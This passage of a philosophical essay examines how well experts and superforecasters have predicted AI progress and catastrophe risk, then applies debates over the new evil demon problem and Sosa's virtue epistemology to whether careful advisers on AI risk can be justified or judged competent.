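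Forecasters have gone on underestimating AI. The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In its report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, and cites the figure as an example of this underestimation.

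Something similar happened with the panel's spring 2026 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about the longest software task an AI system could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had come in under three weeks.

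Superforecasters have since revised their views more than experts have. The survey used a scale of technological importance on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. In nine months, superforecasters' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The median superforecaster now expects AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030.

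Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it slightly. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

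Some forecasts of AI progress have been too fast. "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, described step by step how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% of the pace the scenario described. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. Because they were grading their own predictions, a favourable result would have been more suspect.

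Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the scenario was much less accurate. He compared it with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside the companies and found that, at an 80% success rate, its task lengths were more than a hundred times what either company observed. His comparison concerns real research work, which is messier than benchmark tasks, and a forecaster can underestimate progress on benchmarks while overestimating progress on real work.

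Anyone grading these forecasts also depends on a few sources of measurements. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 71 published measurements of AI progress and found that 52 came from a single METR programme. Those 52 are not independent checks because they use the same set of tasks. Still, the gold medal at the Olympiad does not depend on METR's methods, and it supports the same conclusion as METR's results.

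### Does a mistake about progress discredit a low estimate of risk?

Critics of the low estimates can point to the superforecasters' record on AI progress. According to Hadshar, one of the main disputes among the tournament's participants was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause a catastrophe. Sceptics argued that progress might need new breakthroughs. Superforecasters then underestimated the pace of progress on every AI test in the table. If they gave a low risk partly because they expected slow progress, they should raise their estimate. They also made these forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tournament did not ask them to update.

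The reply is that how capable AI becomes and whether it causes a catastrophe are different questions. Some participants also had arguments for a low risk that did not depend on the speed of AI progress. They thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult in practice, that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. AI's scores on mathematics tests don't bear directly on these points.

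In a survey that the institute ran after the tournament, the superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI experts gave 2%. When the institute told both groups to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose to 1% and the experts' to 6%. The experts' estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do once it existed. Only about 20 AI experts answered, so the exact ratios may not mean much.

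Even so, these figures count against Ana's 0.4%. If her estimate resembles the superforecasters' and rests on similar expectations about progress, faster progress should raise it several-fold. AI that arrives in the 2030s also has longer to do harm before 2100 than AI that arrives in 2070. The superforecasters gave 3% for extinction by 2200 on the same assumption, so the extra time can matter a good deal. Ana could accept all of this and still give an estimate well below the experts' 6%.

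The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it to look for short-term questions whose answers would bring their views closer. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that such answers would close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when such outcomes would happen.

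Another possible explanation for the experts' success on AI is that they expected faster change in every field, and AI happened to be the field where change was fast. On the tournament's green technology questions, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the different questions, so this explanation is only a guess, but it would also fit the fact that high estimates of one risk tended to go with high estimates of the others.

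Ben also cannot rely on the record of the people who foresaw AI's progress. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that their success came mostly from taking trends in computing and capability seriously, and did not extend to politics, geopolitics and culture. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, correctly described chatbots, AI agents and the size of the largest training runs. By Nardo's account, most of its political and cultural predictions failed. Whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe depends partly on how governments, companies and voters respond, and even the best forecasters of AI have a poor record of predicting this.

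## Is a careful reasoner still justified if the facts turn out against them?

Ana or Ben could reason carefully about AI and still be wrong. Few of us would say that careful people had no right to an opinion just because it was false. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about an extreme version of this case, in which someone reasons as well as anybody can and is wrong about nearly everything.

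### The demon's victim

Descartes imagined a demon who fakes all our experiences, and asked how we could know that we are not its victims. The new evil demon problem instead assumes that we know a great deal about the world, and asks what we should say about someone whom a demon really does deceive. Lehrer and Cohen (1983) used such a person as a counterexample to Goldman's reliabilism in "Justification, Truth, and Coherence". They credit the criticism to Cohen, who developed it the following year in "Justification and Truth".

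Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, gives the standard modern version of the problem. Norma is walking around a park and sees what is there. Vicki's mind matches Norma's exactly, but Vicki is floating in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer feeds her the same experiences. When Norma sees a tree, Vicki seems to see one too and believes it is there. She cannot detect the deception, and almost everything she believes about her surroundings is false.

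The argument against reliabilism has four steps, much as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets it out:

1. Norma's beliefs about her surroundings are justified.
2. Vicki's beliefs are just as justified as Norma's.
3. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
4. So a belief can be justified even though an unreliable process produced it.

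Step 2 carries most of the weight, and most philosophers who have written about the case find it intuitive. Lehrer and Cohen argue that when we call a belief justified, we are evaluating how well someone has pursued the goals of inquiry, and Vicki pursues them as well as Norma does. She also has reason to believe that perception is reliable, and an improbable accident that she cannot detect doesn't take her justification away. They do admit some reason to say that deceived people are less well justified than they think. Lehrer therefore distinguished personal justification, which requires a belief to fit with what the person accepts, from "verific" justification, which requires it still to fit once we delete all her errors. Vicki has only the personal kind. (Montmarquet used a similar demon to argue that character traits can be virtues without leading to truth.)

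### Two worlds with the same evidence

Clara and Daniel suit this argument better than Ana and Ben, who hold probabilities instead of plain beliefs, and Ana thought for only an hour. Clara believes AI development is heading for a catastrophe, and Daniel believes it isn't. Each has studied the question for years, looked for the best arguments on the other side, and tried not to go beyond the evidence.

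Imagine two worlds where people have found out exactly the same things up to today. They have the same research papers, test results and expert disagreements, and Clara and Daniel each have the same thoughts in both. The worlds differ in some undiscovered fact about how advanced AI systems will behave, and our own world could be like either. In the doomed world this fact leads to a catastrophe in 2060, so Daniel is wrong. In the safe world no catastrophe ever comes, so Clara is wrong.

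For a reliabilist, a belief can be justified and still be false, since Goldman never required a process to be perfect. Vicki's beliefs are unjustified by this standard because nearly all of them are false, but Clara's belief about AI could be false in the safe world even though her way of thinking usually succeeds there. The reliabilist has to ask how reliable that way of thinking is in each world.

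The answer may depend on which results count. Madison points out that reliabilists must say when a process has to be reliable as well as where. If only results up to today count, the two worlds contain identical results, so Clara is equally justified in both. If later results also count, Clara and Daniel may each be more justified in one world than in the other. Suppose Daniel's method is to expect people to bring new technologies under control in time, and in the doomed world this expectation later fails repeatedly. His belief today could then be unjustified because of events after his death, in which case nobody today could find out whether he is justified.

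### Denying that the victim is justified

Reliabilists can reject step 2. Several have, including Thomas Senor and Jack Lyons, and Sosa called this the "heroic" response. They hold that justification is supposed to be a good route to truth, and Vicki's beliefs have no chance of being true. They usually add that she is rational, and suggest that people who call her justified have confused rationality with justification.

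Critics reply that this is too harsh. Cohen held that we should not hold people responsible for circumstances they could not know about. If Vicki has done something wrong, her reasoning should contain an identifiable error, but it matches Norma's at every step. However, a person can break a rule without being to blame. A driver who passes a speed-limit sign that vandals have altered may be speeding without being at fault, and a belief might likewise fall short of a standard for reasons the believer could not have known.

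Kent Bach and Mylan Engel evaluate the believer separately from the belief. They say that Vicki is justified in believing what she does but that her belief is not justified, because we can judge a believer favourably and still find a defect in how the belief came about. Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel object that a person's being justified in believing something logically entails that her belief in it is justified. Even if they are right about the word "justified", the distinction is useful for advisers, because a minister might admire Clara's diligence and still not know whether to rely on her conclusion.

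### Looking for reliability in other worlds

Most reliabilists have accepted that Vicki is justified and looked for some other setting in which her way of forming beliefs is reliable. In 1986 Goldman proposed judging a process by its reliability in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. We believe that perception is generally reliable, so it is reliable in normal worlds, and Vicki is justified.

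Goldman gave up this theory two years later. One reason was an example he credited to Cohen, in which aliens detect their surroundings by clairvoyance waves as accurately as we do by light. Their beliefs are surely justified, but clairvoyance doesn't work in worlds that fit our beliefs. Goldman also could not say which beliefs, or whose, should define a normal world. Graham adds that our general beliefs may contradict one another, in which case there would be no normal worlds.

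The problem of whose beliefs count is especially serious for Clara and Daniel. Almost everyone agrees that eyesight is reliable, but there is no such agreement about arguments over technology that nobody has built. Clara's reasoning about AI will presumably be reliable in normal worlds defined by her own general beliefs, and Daniel's will be reliable in those defined by his.

Goldman next distinguished two kinds of justification. Strong justification requires a process that is reliable in the environment where the person uses it. A belief is weakly justified if an unreliable process produced it but the person is blameless for holding it. Norma's beliefs are strongly justified and Vicki's are weakly justified. Laurence BonJour objected that this does not capture the intuition that Vicki is just as justified as Norma. Robert Audi raised another difficulty, which is that a deceived perceiver's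 beliefs have more going for them than a brainwashed person's, although both people are blameless. Clara is presumably strongly justified if her method is reliable and weakly justified if it isn't, and nobody can tell which.

Sosa and Comesaña drew a different distinction. In Sosa's terms from that period, a belief is apt-justified if it comes from an ability that is reliable in the believer's own world, and adroit-justified if it comes from an ability that is reliable in our actual world. Vicki's beliefs are therefore adroit-justified but not apt-justified. Philosophers call this view indexical reliabilism because "actual" refers to the speaker's world, just as "here" refers to the speaker's location.

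Graham points out an odd result of indexical reliabilism. We speak truly if we say that Vicki's beliefs are justified, because perception is reliable in our world, but she speaks falsely if she says the same about herself, because perception is not reliable in hers. Ask Zaar's *A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism* (2023) defends the theory against some critics but concludes that it is not yet tenable. Its supporters still have to explain how "actually reliable" works without splitting justification into two concepts.

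Indexical reliabilism is even harder to apply to Clara than to Vicki. We know, or at least assume, that our world is not Vicki's, but it could be the doomed world or the safe world. Whether we are right to call Clara's belief adroit-justified depends on how well her method works in our world, and people who disagree about AI disagree about that too.

### The victim's past

Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer proposed "home world" reliabilism in 2005. They started from the idea that what we think about depends partly on our surroundings. Someone who grew up among people who used the word "gold" for a different yellow metal would not be thinking about gold when she used it, even if her brain matched ours exactly. Someone deceived by a demon since birth therefore could not have our thoughts. Majors and Sawyer held that a belief is justified only if the process that produced it is reliable in the environments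 that gave the person's thoughts their content.

Comesaña had already pointed out in 2002 that the problem returns in cases of switching. Suppose a woman lives normally until the day after her thirtieth birthday, when the demon begins to deceive her. She has the same thoughts we do, and she seems no less justified than she was the day before. A home-world reliabilist can agree only by treating the demon's decision as if it had moved her to a different environment. Someone who cares about reliability may find it odd that such a change makes no difference to her justification.

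On this theory, Clara and Daniel should each get the same verdict in both worlds, since the two worlds share a past. But in that past they learned what computers and disasters are without ever encountering a catastrophe caused by AI, so it contains no cases in which their way of judging such catastrophes succeeded or failed.

Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, argues that the reliabilist doesn't need these amendments. A vase can be fragile even if it never breaks, and a process can be disposed to produce true beliefs even if something always prevents it from doing so. On this view step 3 is false, because Vicki's perception is still reliable. Madison replies with a stronger demon that deceives Vicki and her counterparts in every possible world. Her perception could then never produce a true belief, so it would have no disposition to do so, yet she would seem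 just as justified. He adds that a vase's fragility depends on what it is made of, whereas a process's reliability depends on where someone uses it. The dispositional approach still has defenders, including Ask Zaar (2025), in *A Reliabilism without Counterexamples and Reference Class Problems*.

Baysan's analogy supports Vicki's case more than Clara's. We can tell that an unbroken vase is fragile because we have seen others like it break. Vicki relies on perception, which we have likewise seen work in ordinary conditions. Clara's method may be disposed to reach the truth about AI, but we have never seen a method of that kind do so.

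### Proper function

Graham thinks none of these replies explains why being reliable in some other setting should help justify Vicki's perceptual beliefs in the vat. He compares her perception to Scottish banknotes. They would buy coffee in Glasgow, but that does not make them worth anything in a New Jersey café.

Graham's own answer uses the idea of a function. The heart exists because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is its function, while the noise it makes is only a side effect. A heart works normally when it works as it did when it acquired that function. Graham assumes that human perception also has a function, that of reliably producing true beliefs. It works normally when it works in the way that produced true beliefs in the conditions that shaped it. Its reliability in those conditions is therefore part of what makes its present working normal, even when it produces a false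 belief.

Graham then divides warrant, his word for justification in a broad sense, into grades. A perceptual belief has the first grade if the system that produced it is working normally, the second if the believer is also in normal conditions, and the third if the belief is also true as a result. (Sosa's account, which evaluates beliefs much as one evaluates an archer's shots, has a similar structure.) Vicki has only the first grade. Graham compares her to a car on a mechanic's lift, which can't go anywhere but may be running properly. On this view, the heroic reliabilists are right that she lacks something important, but she still has some warrant, which they deny.

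Graham's reply does not fully satisfy the intuition behind step 2. Evolution sometimes favours inaccurate perception, as when a rabbit benefits from seeing danger where there is none. A creature could have exactly the same experiences as Vicki even if its perception had never been reliable, and internalists would call it justified too. Graham disagrees: "No reliability in special circumstances, no warrant in any circumstances."

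This condition is hard for Clara to meet. Graham allows a function to arise from evolution, trial-and-error learning or what a part does to keep an organism going, but all of these require past success. Ana's skill at short-term questions may have such a history, because she learned from her scores, but no one has learned to foresee AI catastrophes in this way. We could instead say that Clara is using her general capacity to reason, which presumably acquired the function of reaching truth by succeeding in other matters. If so, she has first-grade warrant in both worlds, and Daniel has it too, provided that each is reasoning properly. This raises the generality problem again, because we have to decide whether to count their thinking as general reasoning or as a special kind of forecasting.

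### Justified or only excused?

Some philosophers accept that Vicki deserves no blame but deny that she is justified. Timothy Williamson holds that a belief is justified only if it meets the basic standard for beliefs, which he takes to be knowledge. Other standards derive from this one, such as being disposed to meet it and doing what someone with that disposition would do in the same situation. People who meet only the derived standards have an excuse.

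Madison, in *On Justifications and Excuses*, illustrates the idea with a law that allows people to cross the road only at a crosswalk. An anarchist paints a fake crosswalk that looks just like a real one, and a law-abiding pedestrian uses it. The pedestrian has broken the law, but any law-abiding person would have done the same. In the same way, Vicki lacks knowledge but believes what someone disposed to have knowledge would believe in her place.

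In *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, Littlejohn rejects a common objection that he calls a contrast argument. It holds that Vicki's beliefs must be justified because they are better than merely blameless ones, such as those produced by brainwashing. Littlejohn distinguishes excuses from exemptions, which apply to infants and others who lack the capacities that responsibility requires. Someone who kills an apparent attacker because she reasonably but wrongly believes her life is in danger may have an excuse, and it would be degrading to suggest that this makes her like an infant. An excuse of this kind requires good reasoning, just as a slip excuses an accident only if the person had taken reasonable care. We should therefore expect to admire Vicki whether her beliefs are justified or only excused.

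Madison replies that we find out what the standards for belief are by asking which beliefs deserve criticism. Vicki's beliefs are false, which is bad, but she has done nothing wrong. Similarly, someone who runs over an invisible child has caused something terrible and may deeply regret it, but has not acted wrongly. Vicki would have deserved criticism if she had refused to believe that she had hands or suspended judgement about it. Since her actual beliefs deserve none, he concludes that they meet the standard and are justified. He repairs the contrast argument by adding excuses to the options it eliminates.

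This reply depends on what an excuse is. Madison treats an excused act as wrong and therefore open to criticism, although the excuse reduces or removes the blame. Littlejohn defines an excuse as a defence that makes criticism inappropriate even though the person lacked sufficient reason. On that definition, we would expect an excused belief not to be open to criticism, so Madison's step from "not open to criticism" to "justified" assumes what he needs to prove. The dispute is not purely verbal, because the two also disagree about whether a belief can fall short of its proper standard when the believer has made no mistake.

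Whether Littlejohn or Madison is right makes little difference to assigning blame. Suppose Daniel advises the minister, she takes no precautions, and the catastrophe comes. Littlejohn would excuse Daniel only if he reasoned as carefully as anyone could expect, and Madison would consider him justified only if his belief was not open to criticism. Either way, an investigator would look at the same things, such as which arguments he considered, what he ignored and how far his confidence went beyond his evidence.

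The difference is greater before anyone knows the outcome. If the basic standard for belief is truth, as Littlejohn has argued, then Clara meets it in the doomed world and has at most an excuse in the safe one, while the reverse holds for Daniel. The minister could apply this standard only if she knew whether the catastrophe was coming. A knowledge standard is stricter still. Whichever of Clara and Daniel is right about AI probably does not know it, so perhaps neither is justified in either world.

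### What counts as the same evidence

Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, describes a case closer to Clara's than Vicki's is. A scrupulous person in a demon's world believes in global warming because she has apparently learned that the oceans are getting warmer and the glaciers are retreating. She inferred her belief from other claims instead of seeing that it is true. Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what she knows. The claims this believer accepts about oceans and glaciers are false, so she knows nothing about either. On his view, then, she seems to have no evidence and her belief seems irrational, which Kelly finds hard to accept.

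Williamson earlier replied that the victim still knows how things appear to her, and that this knowledge supports her belief. Kelly doubts that people often form beliefs about appearances. He imagines two victims whose beliefs about the world respond equally well to how things look, though only one also forms beliefs about how things look. It would be strange if only that one were rational. More recently, Williamson has said that the victim's evidence does not support her belief, and that we think well of the belief because it comes from good dispositions. Kelly thinks this change was a mistake.

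The two AI worlds avoid this problem because the research papers are real in both and Clara knows what they report. Even on Williamson's theory, her evidence should be the same in both worlds, unless we count Clara or Daniel as already knowing how AI will turn out. This makes the example fairer than the original, since nobody has deceived either of them about anything they have read or seen, and they differ only in what they infer from it.

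### The verdicts side by side

The table gives each theory's verdict on Vicki and Clara. The last two columns also apply to Daniel if we swap the two worlds.

| Theory | Vicki | Clara in the doomed world | Clara in the safe world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reliabilism | Not justified | Unknown | Unknown, and may differ from the doomed world |
| Normal worlds | Justified | No verdict | No verdict |
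| Strong and weak justification | Weakly justified | Strongly or weakly justified, but we can't tell which | Strongly or weakly justified, but we can't tell which |
| Indexical reliabilism | Adroit-justified, not apt-justified | Unknown | Unknown |
| Home world | Justified if she once lived normally | No verdict | No verdict |
| Proper function | First-grade warrant | First-grade warrant if she is using general reasoning | First-grade warrant if she is using general reasoning |
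| Truth as the standard | Excused | Meets the standard | Excused |
| Knowledge as the standard | Excused | Excused unless she knows | Excused |
| Evidentialism | Justified | Justified if the evidence supports her belief | Same as in the doomed world |

The verdict "excused" depends on Clara having been as careful as the example says. The evidentialist verdict comes from Feldman and Conee's view that the quality of a person's evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Clara has the same evidence in both worlds, so this verdict is the same whatever happens in 2060.

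### Where the analogy with the demon fails

Vicki uses perception, which we take to be reliable in our world, in normal worlds, in the place where she grew up and in the conditions that shaped human eyes. The reliabilists who defend her disagree about which of these settings matters, but whichever they choose, they can call her justified without giving up the link between justification and truth.

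Nobody can name such a setting for Clara. To adapt Graham's comparison, Vicki has banknotes that are good in Glasgow, while Clara has notes that no one has ever tried to spend. Clara's notes may be good, and so may Daniel's, but the fact that some foreign notes are valid is no evidence about theirs. Most of the reliabilist entries for Clara in the table are therefore blank or conditional. Her method might be unreliable in every world, including the one where her conclusion is true, in which case she would be right by luck.

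The analogy also fails in a way that helps Clara and Daniel. Something has interfered with Vicki's connection to the world, and all her beliefs about her surroundings suffer. Clara and Daniel can check most of their premises, such as how a current AI system behaves in a test, and can find and correct errors in their reasoning. But they cannot check how often arguments from such premises lead to true conclusions about catastrophe.

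### Internalism or suspended judgement?

An internalist can judge Clara's belief without waiting to find out whether her method is reliable. This is a weak argument for internalism as an account of what justification is. A reliabilist may reply that the belief is either justified or not, even though nobody can find out which, just as there may be facts about the distant past that nobody can recover. It is a better argument for internalism as a standard that the minister can use now.

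Even then, internalists cannot simply apply their verdict on Vicki to Clara. Lehrer and Cohen argued that the demon's victim is justified because we have reason to believe that perception is reliable. Cohen repeated this condition in 1984, in a passage that Littlejohn quotes. Clara has far less reason to believe that her method is reliable, especially if she has read about the forecasting tournaments. On Lehrer and Cohen's theory, a belief is justified only if the person's reliability is probable given everything else she accepts. Vicki's belief meets this condition, but Clara's does not if she doubts that anyone is reliable on this subject. Lehrer and Cohen also hold that someone whose perceptual beliefs are mostly true, but who cannot evaluate their reliability, has useful information rather than knowledge.

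Feldman and Conee's version of internalism doesn't require a person to think herself reliable, but careful reasoning alone doesn't justify her belief. The same evidence cannot support both the claim that a catastrophe is coming and the claim that it isn't. If Clara and Daniel share all their evidence, at most one of them is justified, however carefully they have reasoned. If the evidence is evenly balanced, neither is, and both should suspend judgement. Both could be justified only if their evidence differed, for instance because Clara had spent years working with AI systems and had noticed things she could not easily put into words.

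Madison's test of asking what deserves criticism also gives a different result here. He thinks Vicki would deserve criticism for suspending judgement about whether she has hands, but it is hard to see why Clara or Daniel would deserve criticism for suspending judgement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. So even if we agree with Madison about Vicki, we have no reason yet to think that a careful person must take a side about AI.

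Suspending judgement does not support Daniel's position, however, because if nobody can vouch for Clara's reasons for alarm, the same is true of his reasons for calm. Someone who suspends judgement on both of their beliefs can still take precautions, since preparing for a catastrophe doesn't require thinking it likely. If the minister gave equal weight to Ana's 0.4% and Ben's 3%, her estimate would be 1.7%, more than four times Ana's.

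## Can a reasoner be called competent before any success has been seen?

The minister can suspend judgement about AI catastrophe and still form a view of her advisers. People often credit someone with an ability before she has used it when it matters. An airline trusts a new captain to land with a failed engine, although she has probably done so only in a simulator. Whether the minister could trust Ana or Ben in that way depends on what a competence is and what counts as evidence of one. Ernest Sosa gives an unusually detailed answer.

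### Beliefs as shots at a target

Sosa treats a belief as an attempt to get something right and judges it as we might judge an archer's shot. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, he developed the comparison in 2005 lectures later published as *A Virtue Epistemology*. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Greco, in a review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations*, describes a shot that is accurate and adroit but not apt. The archer aims well, but one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Similarly, a belief is apt if it is true because the believer was competent. Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge, the lowest grade of knowledge.

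Ana's estimate is a probability, so let us say she succeeds if it is close to the real chance of a catastrophe. Nobody can observe that chance. But an experienced coach can often tell from an archer's stance and release that a shot was adroit while the arrow is still in the air, so the minister can still try to judge Ana's skill.

### Seat, shape and situation

For Sosa, a competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries, and a complete competence has three parts. Carter (2017), reviewing Sosa's *Epistemology*, explains them with Sosa's example of driving. The seat, which Sosa also calls the skill, lies in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, and she keeps it while asleep or drunk. Her shape is her present condition, such as being awake and sober. Her situation is her surroundings, such as the light and the road surface. A good driver who is wide awake on black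 ice has the seat and the shape but not the situation, so she lacks the complete competence.

In *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling defend Sosa's distinction between having a skill and being in a condition to use it. They point out that a drunk archer, who may seem to have simply lost his skill, only has to sober up to shoot well again, whereas learning to shoot took him years.

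Not every disposition to succeed is a competence. Sosa argued in 2010 that which ones count depends partly on the conditions in which a society values good performance. A driver's competence doesn't depend on how she would drive underwater after a gallon of wine, because no community cares about such driving. The required success rate also varies by activity. Carter notes in *De Minimis Normativism* that a basketball player who makes just under half her free throws is not skilled at them, but a baseball batter who succeeded that often would be skilled at batting.

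This makes competence partly a matter of what people care about. Forecasting tournaments mostly reward success on questions that resolve within a few years. A government could decide to care about forecasts of extinction instead, but that would not make Ana any good at them. In *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, Gómez Alonso (2021) argues that communities choose the threshold for competence, but a person's own nature settles how much of the relevant power she has. He imagines someone with ordinary eyesight in a world whose air is so dense that she can recognise objects only from ten inches away. People there might call her sight poor, and we would call it good, but her power to see is the same in both worlds.

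### Choosing which shots to take

In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa described a higher standard than aptness. A performance is fully apt only if it is apt and a competent judgement of the risk of failure guides the performer to success. In Marshall's interview with him, *The Virtue Epistemologists* (2016), Sosa gives the example of Diana, a drunk huntress who takes a long shot in the dark. If she hits the prey because of her great dexterity, the shot is apt, but she was foolish to take it.

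In Carter's example, the basketball player Stephen Curry is practising free throws into the early morning. His muscles are almost too tired for reliable shooting, but he doesn't notice, and he shoots and scores. The shot is apt because he was still just within his limits. It isn't fully apt, because he would have taken the same shot if he had been slightly more tired. It would also not be fully apt if he knew he was fit to shoot but tossed a coin to decide whether to shoot.

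When Sosa talks about risk, he means only the risk of missing. Feeding a starving family does not make a hunter's shot any better as a shot. Likewise, the horror of human extinction does not make Ana's estimate better or worse as an estimate, though it may be a reason to demand more evidence before relying on it.

Sosa also uses the higher standard to distinguish judging from guessing. A quiz contestant who guesses wants to be right but doesn't expect to be right through competence, whereas an oncologist making a diagnosis aims to be right through her competence. The minister can therefore ask whether Ana was judging or guessing when she said 0.4%. If she would have answered just as readily on a subject she knew was beyond her, she was closer to guessing.

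### Competence that nobody has seen at work

The case for crediting someone with competence in advance is that dispositions can exist unused, as the fragility of Baysan's unbroken vase does. Gómez Alonso points out that it would be strange to say a glass wrapped in styrofoam lacks the power to break, because the wrapping only stops the glass from exercising that power. If competences are dispositions, Ana may be competent to judge the risk of an AI catastrophe even if nobody ever sees her succeed.

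We can sometimes detect an unused disposition from the underlying features that explain it. Before anyone has dropped a piece of a newly invented glass, an engineer can estimate how easily it will crack by measuring its stiffness and the size of its flaws, because the theory linking these properties to cracking has worked for other materials. We can also infer a disposition from performance on similar tasks, as a hospital does when it lets an experienced surgeon attempt a new variant of a familiar operation.

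Neither inference requires an outcome of exactly the kind in question, but both require outcomes of some kind and a reason to think that they carry over to the new kind. One of Sosa's examples shows how easily that reason can fail. Most people can tell at a glance that a figure has three sides, but hardly anyone can do the same for twelve. The two tasks look alike, yet someone could have a perfect record on triangles and be unable to recognize a twelve-sided figure at a glance.

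### Ana's competence, part by part

Suppose the minister tries to infer Ana's competence on AI catastrophe. She starts with the seat, meaning Ana's lasting skills. Ana has done well on hundreds of scored questions, too many for luck to explain, so the minister is 95% confident that Ana has such skills. They might include looking up how often similar things have happened and revising her estimates in small steps when news arrives.

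The minister is less sure of Ana's shape, because Ana thought about AI for only an hour and may have been bored. But shape is easy to check and often easy to fix. The minister can look up whether Ana's quick forecasts score as well as her slow ones, or pay her to spend another month on the question. Suppose the minister is 80% confident that Ana was in good enough shape.

Ana's case is harder because she earned her scores on questions with plenty of past cases to consult, where the world changed little before the answer came and she soon learned how she had done. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein regard this kind of regularity and feedback as conditions for trusting expert intuition. The question about AI has no past cases and runs to the end of the century, and advanced AI might itself change the patterns on which Ana relies. We know which driving skills carry over from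 dry roads to ice because we have watched good drivers on ice, but we have no comparable observations of good forecasters predicting extinction.

If *s* is the minister's confidence that the situation suits Ana's skills, her confidence that Ana has the complete competence is 0.95 × 0.8 × *s*, or 0.76*s*. That is 68% if *s* is 90%, but only 7.6% if *s* is 10%. In the second case, even complete certainty about Ana's seat and shape would raise it only to 10%. More scores on short-term questions would mostly increase the minister's confidence in the part she was already surest of.

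Ben has no scored record, so the minister might be only 50% confident in his seat. After his two years of study she might be 95% confident in his shape, which makes the probability that he is competent 0.475*s*. If *s* were the same for both advisers, Ana would be 1.6 times as likely as Ben to be competent. But Ben developed his methods by working on this very question, and they may suit it better than hers. If his *s* is more than 1.6 times hers, he is more likely than Ana to be competent. These figures are invented, but with any others the comparison would still depend on a ratio that nobody can measure.

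Engineers can make the simulators that train airline captains behave like real aircraft because they have data from real flights to match them against. An exercise that simulated an AI catastrophe might teach Ana and Ben something, but nobody could check how closely it resembled a real one.

### Do dispositions do any work?

In *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions*, Siscoe argues that appealing to dispositions does not rescue reliabilism about justification. He tests the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a disposition to believe the truth, using four of metaphysicians' accounts of dispositions. One of his cases, from Alvin Plantinga, is a patient whose brain lesion makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. The belief is always true when the lesion produces it, but the patient has no reason for it and his doctor has told him that he has no lesion. Siscoe argues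 that every account either counts the lesion as a disposition to believe the truth or can exclude it only by an arbitrary stipulation.

His argument is about justification, but the four accounts also make it hard for the minister to judge whether Ana is competent. On the simplest account, Ana is disposed to get the answer right if she would get it right if she tried. She has already tried, so she is competent if and only if 0.4% is about right, and the minister must again wait for the outcome. A second account adds that conditions must be normal, but nobody can say what is normal for an event without precedent. On a third, Ana must succeed in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which she tries. Cases close to the actual world count for more, but people who disagree about AI also disagree about what those cases are like. The fourth treats dispositions as basic properties that point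 towards their results, so it gives the minister no cases to count.

Sosa has a partial defence. Siscoe himself observes that Sosa's later work relies on competences, which are dispositions within selected conditions, more than on dispositions in general. Gómez Alonso goes further and refuses to define competences by what would happen in other possible worlds. He thinks a competence is a power that a person has because of what she is like now, and that it stays the same wherever she goes. That seems a reasonable account of what Ana's competence would be if she had it, but it is less useful to the minister, since a power that circumstances prevent Ana from using will not improve the advice.

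### The regress of risk assessments

Full aptness seems to require an endless series of assessments, as Buhr and colleagues explain. Suppose Ana's estimate is fully apt only if she competently judges that she is well placed to make it. That judgement is also a performance, so it is fully apt only if she competently judges that she is good at telling when she is well placed. The same applies to this further judgement, and so on.

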